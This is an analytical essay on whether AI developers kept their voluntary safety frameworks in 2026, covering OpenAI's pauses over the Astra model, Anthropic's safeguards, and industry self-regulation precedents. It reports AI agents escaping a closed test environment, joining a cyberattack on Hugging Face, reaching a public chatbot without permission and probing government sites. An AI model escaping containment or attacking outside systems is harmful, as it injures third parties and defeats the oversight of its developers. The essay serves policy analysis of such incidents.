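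Developers can also keep their voluntary promises separate from their legal ones. Anthropic covers SB 53 in separate compliance documents and keeps its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for the catastrophic risks it considers most important. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how it meets Californian and European requirements, and said its *Preparedness Framework* also covers internal practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). If California can enforce only the document a company publishes to comply with SB 53, some of the most expensive promises may remain voluntary. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk might apply to a company that lied about keeping such a promise, but probably not to one that openly abandoned it.

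Federal legislation could also replace the state rules. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought parts of a leaked bill drafted by Anthropic were stronger than an existing federal proposal. But the bill would have overridden so much state law that he doubted whether it was better than passing nothing.

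## Whether the frameworks held when keeping them was costly

In August 2026, OpenAI had to apply the highest level of its *Preparedness Framework* for the first time, to an unreleased model called Astra. The question is whether the framework made OpenAI give up more than it could expect to save on its own losses.

### OpenAI's pause over Astra

In July, before anyone had finished testing Astra, thousands of AI agents in an OpenAI test broke out of a closed environment, and hundreds of them joined a cyberattack on Hugging Face (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Astra was not among the models involved.

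| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 20 July | Discovered the attack on Hugging Face and moved to stop it |
| Late July | Began a two-week pause in some training of its newest models |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and paused work on the model that fell short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would revise the framework |
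| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |

The model came out in September. An OpenAI spokesperson had said the release was late by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*). The delay came partly from the pause and partly from extra safety work.

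OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no dollar amount. Its most precise figure is for monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. If that work took a quarter of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would add 5% to the company's total. Constantin reports that OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the monitoring, so the company bore the expense.

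As a rough estimate, if OpenAI had annual sales of $40 billion and Astra would raise them by a tenth, each week of delay in releasing Astra would cost about $77 million in sales, and four weeks would cost about $300 million.

Self-interest could justify spending that much. If OpenAI was worth $1 trillion, an attack by Astra that took 1% off its value would cost the owners $10 billion. The delay would pay for itself if it made such an attack 3 percentage points less likely. Even if lost research time raised the cost of the delay to $1 billion, the owners would break even if it reduced by one percentage point the chance of a scandal that cost them a tenth of the company's value.

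After July, OpenAI had good reason to think such a scandal possible. It had taken a week to notice the attack on Hugging Face. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained to reporters that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin). Hugging Face knew whose agents had broken in, so this was one of the rare AI harms that outsiders could trace to a developer. The states that sued OpenAI in October used the incident against it.

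OpenAI also had its staff and investors to consider. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to go public and had recently lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the safety non-profit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more of its researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

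### What the framework added

The two-week pause began before OpenAI had the test results that suggested Astra might be Critical. It was therefore a response to the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI later cited both the attack and the results as reasons for slowing down. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development over safety. Its framework was by then more than two and a half years old.

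The framework's text would not have required that pause. It requires protection during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not rated any of the models that attacked Hugging Face as Critical. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had the lower rating of High.

The evidence that the framework held is stronger from 7 August. OpenAI told Axios that it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It had reached its conclusion about the Critical threshold only the night before, from a few days of preliminary results, and could have waited for firmer ones. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra projects were still waiting to meet the new standard.

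OpenAI might well have done most of this anyway, since another escape by a more capable model would have been worse for the company than the first. The framework may have had more effect on the timing and breadth of the measures than on the decision to take them. It gave staff a threshold they could cite before Astra had harmed anyone.

The restrictions on customers are better evidence of concern for outsiders. Forlini reports that OpenAI regarded cybersecurity services as a critical source of revenue. Yet the company initially gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's hacking skills. If a criminal used Astra to attack a hospital, the harm would fall on the hospital and its patients, and the attack might not be traced to OpenAI. The company also accepted that the model would sometimes refuse honest customers. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for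 forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

But OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident in the safeguards, and the first testers included the American government, a valuable customer. OpenAI had also publicly rated Astra as dangerous, so if a criminal then used the model in a major attack, lawyers or journalists could cite that rating against the company. The framework may have made the restrictions more profitable for OpenAI by increasing what it stood to lose without them.

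*OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes Altman as saying the work would take "hopefully not too long." OpenAI alone judged when it had done enough. It concluded that Astra's protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard critics had already called undefined, while it was rewriting the framework that contains that standard. The revision could make the rules stricter, since OpenAI said the old ones covered too little of the training process, but OpenAI wrote the old rules and is also writing the new ones.

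### Anthropic carries on

Four days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said it would not need one. It argued that its most capable models could go ahead if the company followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Anthropic's models had also entered outside systems during tests, but they did so through internet access that someone had given them by mistake, not by breaking out of a closed environment.

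The contrast could mean that OpenAI's framework worked, which has a threshold for hacking ability that Anthropic's policy lacks. Two companies with similar products and similar accidents would then have acted differently because their promises differed. But OpenAI's accident was more serious and had exposed a larger gap in its precautions, so the company also had more to fix. The evidence covers only two companies and one summer, so it can't separate these explanations.

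Anthropic may have slowed down more than its statement suggested. In September, the Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training, but it gave no source. Anthropic later paused general releases of new advanced models. This could cost it more than OpenAI's restraint cost OpenAI, depending on how long the pause lasts and what Anthropic gains from it.

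### The second pause

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI improved its security, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and again stopped training its most capable models. It also stopped running them internally. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

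北京商报 reports that OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, so the company lost research time and compute but kept its existing sales.

This pause is in some ways more impressive than the first, because a few questions to a chatbot did no serious harm and OpenAI could have closed the gap without stopping everything. But OpenAI had just admitted that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, and lawmakers were pressing developers to slow down. A second attack on the scale of July's would have been very hard to explain to them.

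### Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025

An earlier case has the advantage that no accident preceded it. On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections its policy required for models that could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons. The company had not established that the model could do this but, unlike with earlier models, had not been able to rule it out.

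The protections included filters on what users could ask and what the model could answer. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper from Anthropic, reported that an early version of such filters added about 24% to the compute needed to answer users. The version Anthropic deployed may have needed less. The company took on a running expense to prevent an attack whose victims would mostly be strangers. Customers didn't have much reason to pay extra for the filters, and some biologists would find them a nuisance.

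This case is closer to the fraud filter than Astra is, though Anthropic also had private reasons for the safeguards. A biological attack planned with Claude would probably have ruined the company, and its reputation for caution helped it recruit. It also released the model the same day it announced the safeguards, so outsiders could not see whether they had delayed the release.

Anthropic paid for the filters but weakened its security requirement eight days before it took effect, dropping sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers its security had to stop. Under the old wording, the company would have had to defend the model against them, withhold the model or break its promise. Its reasons for the change were respectable, and nobody outside the company knows whether it could have met the old standard in time. But it could have narrowed the list well before May 2025, while the requirement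 was still hypothetical.

### Releases that critics called breaches

OpenAI has faced at least two accusations of putting a release ahead of its framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests were complete. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. It ran the tests and rated the model safe enough to release. The episode suggests that the deadline shaped the testing, which the framework was supposed to prevent, but it does not suggest that OpenAI released a model its rules forbade.

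In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment for such a model and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Even if California agreed with The Midas Project, the fine would be far smaller than the cost of delaying the release.

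Both readings of the sentence may have been made in good faith. But when a safeguard is expensive and the company interprets its own rules, it usually settles an ambiguity in favor of the less expensive reading.

### Voluntary promises across whole industries

Individual cases attract attention because they are unusual, so studies that score every participant in a programme are useful. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used a detailed marking scheme to grade 16 companies that had accepted eight commitments first announced in 2023, based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was slightly over half.

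The companies did worst on a promise to protect their models' weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The low scores more likely mean that companies disclosed little about their security than that they had none, since weights are among a developer's most valuable property and it has a strong selfish reason to protect them. OpenAI's 83% likewise shows that the company discloses a lot, but is weaker evidence of how much it has spent.

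The chemical industry offers a longer record, with measurements that don't depend on companies' own accounts. After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical makers' trade association required its members to join Responsible Care, a programme in which they promised to improve their environmental and safety practices. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members kept their promises, and the association did not punish those that broke them.

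In *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using data on toxic releases that more than 3,000 chemical plants reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members, which might only mean that dirty firms had more reason to join. But after the programme began, members did not improve faster than other firms, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without penalties, because careless firms can join and benefit from the programme's reputation.

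Two later studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, both published in 2013, accounted for firms choosing whether to join by using their characteristics before the programme to predict membership. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* found that membership cut accidents by more than two-thirds.

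This difference is what we would expect if firms look after their own losses. An explosion destroys the company's plant, injures its workers and makes the news, whereas routine pollution mostly affects neighbours and is hard to trace. The voluntary programme may have helped firms prevent accidents they already had reason to fear, while doing nothing for outsiders. Its management checklists may also have been better suited to preventing accidents than to reducing pollution. If the pattern carried over to AI, frameworks would do more to stop agents from breaking into Hugging Face than to stop fraudsters from using a chatbot.

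AI frameworks could work better than Responsible Care because each company writes and signs its own, which makes it harder for a careless developer to go unnoticed in the group. The largest developers now also face fines in California. But regulators could measure toxic releases every year, and nobody has a comparable measure of how much a developer's models endanger other people.

### Resignations

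Employees see more than outsiders do, and some have left because of what they saw. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 over safety. Jan Leike, who led the team that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its compute, left in May of that year and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

The protests resumed in 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, as the Center for AI Safety reported in *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally put the risk of human extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI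 replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

OpenAI could by then point to two pauses in support of that answer. Robinson had inside knowledge of the safety reports, so his criticism deserves more weight than most. Still, people who resign may not represent the whole staff, and colleagues who thought the company was careful enough had no reason to say so publicly. Resignations also do not show that a company violated its framework, since an employee may object that the rules themselves are too weak.

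The prospect of resignations does change the company's calculation. If 30 researchers would leave over a reckless release and each would cost $10 million to replace, a delay that kept them would save $300 million, as much as the four weeks of Astra sales lost in the earlier example. This incentive lasts only while unhappy staff remain, because once they have left, the next reckless release costs the company less.

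### Requests for joint limits

The companies have defended their own conduct while asking for rules that would bind everyone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the means to slow AI down if necessary (Fortune (2026)). Anthropic had suggested a worldwide arrangement in June, modelled loosely on missile treaties. It said that all the leading labs would have to take part and show that they had complied, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

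Amodei set out a three-step plan that autumn. Companies would give outside evaluators the same sort of access employees have. Democratic governments would work with industry to control the pace of AI. The United States would seek agreement with China on safety while continuing to restrict China's access to chips. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. In November, Amodei also outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and impose speed limits. He rejects a complete halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first.

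In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Altman and Brockman argued that shared rules would keep careful developers from falling behind, and said that OpenAI had paused in September "at a real competitive cost".

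They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, where lower is better. Pachocki had already published OpenAI's scores. He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer idea of the company's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in relying on this one. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

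- **It misses later training.** Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, had almost the same score after the first stage. Anthropic's index of overall ability gives them 127 and 142.5. A limit based on the first stage would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.
- **It is easy to cheat.** A developer could change its training so that the score looked worse while the model was as capable as before.
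- **It could increase the danger.** Developers would put more effort into the second stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan thinks this stage is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour.

He proposed also tracking a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These objections are sensible, and a single bad measure could do harm, but they also postpone agreement. Each company has an interest in which measures are chosen, because a limit on one kind of training restrains whichever company depends on it most.

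### Admission or excuse

The companies may be admitting that they can't afford to be careful alone, as the race models predict. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the world will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling up AI over five years, which developers will have to earn back by outpacing their competitors. Amodei wrote in January that the race would make it ever harder to concentrate on the risks of uncontrolled AI, and called legislation "the only solution" (*From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*).

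A less charitable interpretation is that asking for joint limits is a way to avoid individual ones. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post, calls it convenient for a company with billions of dollars coming in to propose that its competitors stop developing, since its own income would continue during the pause. Quartz agrees with Amodei that AI companies are in a trap, but adds that he is "standing in it, collecting revenue". Kokotajlo told Mills that the leading companies could simply stop using their computing power to improve their models.

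The American government's attitude gives the sceptics some support, because a developer takes little risk by asking for limits that the government has said it doesn't want. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes a Treasury official: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

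A self-interested company can still be sincere in asking for a rule that slows everyone, since even the selfish firms in Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model want one. What each company does before a rule exists is a better test of its sincerity. OpenAI and Anthropic gave their rivals useful information by publishing their scores, and outside evaluators may find things that Anthropic would rather keep quiet. A joint limit would need both kinds of openness, so a company that only wanted an excuse would have less reason to offer them.

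A company could go further, without giving anything up immediately, by naming a limit and promising to stop there if its main rivals made the same promise. Anthropic's policy includes a weak version of this for models that can automate AI research. In its November proposal, OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, but it doesn't name a point at which it would stop.

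The pauses of 2026 also weaken the claim that developers can't hold back while their rivals continue, at least on a small scale. OpenAI interrupted its most advanced training twice in three months while its rivals continued, yet it released Astra only a few weeks late and kept ChatGPT open throughout. The argument for joint rules is convincing for a delay of a year, since a developer that gave up its lead for that long might never recover it, but it is a poor reason to refuse another month of tests.
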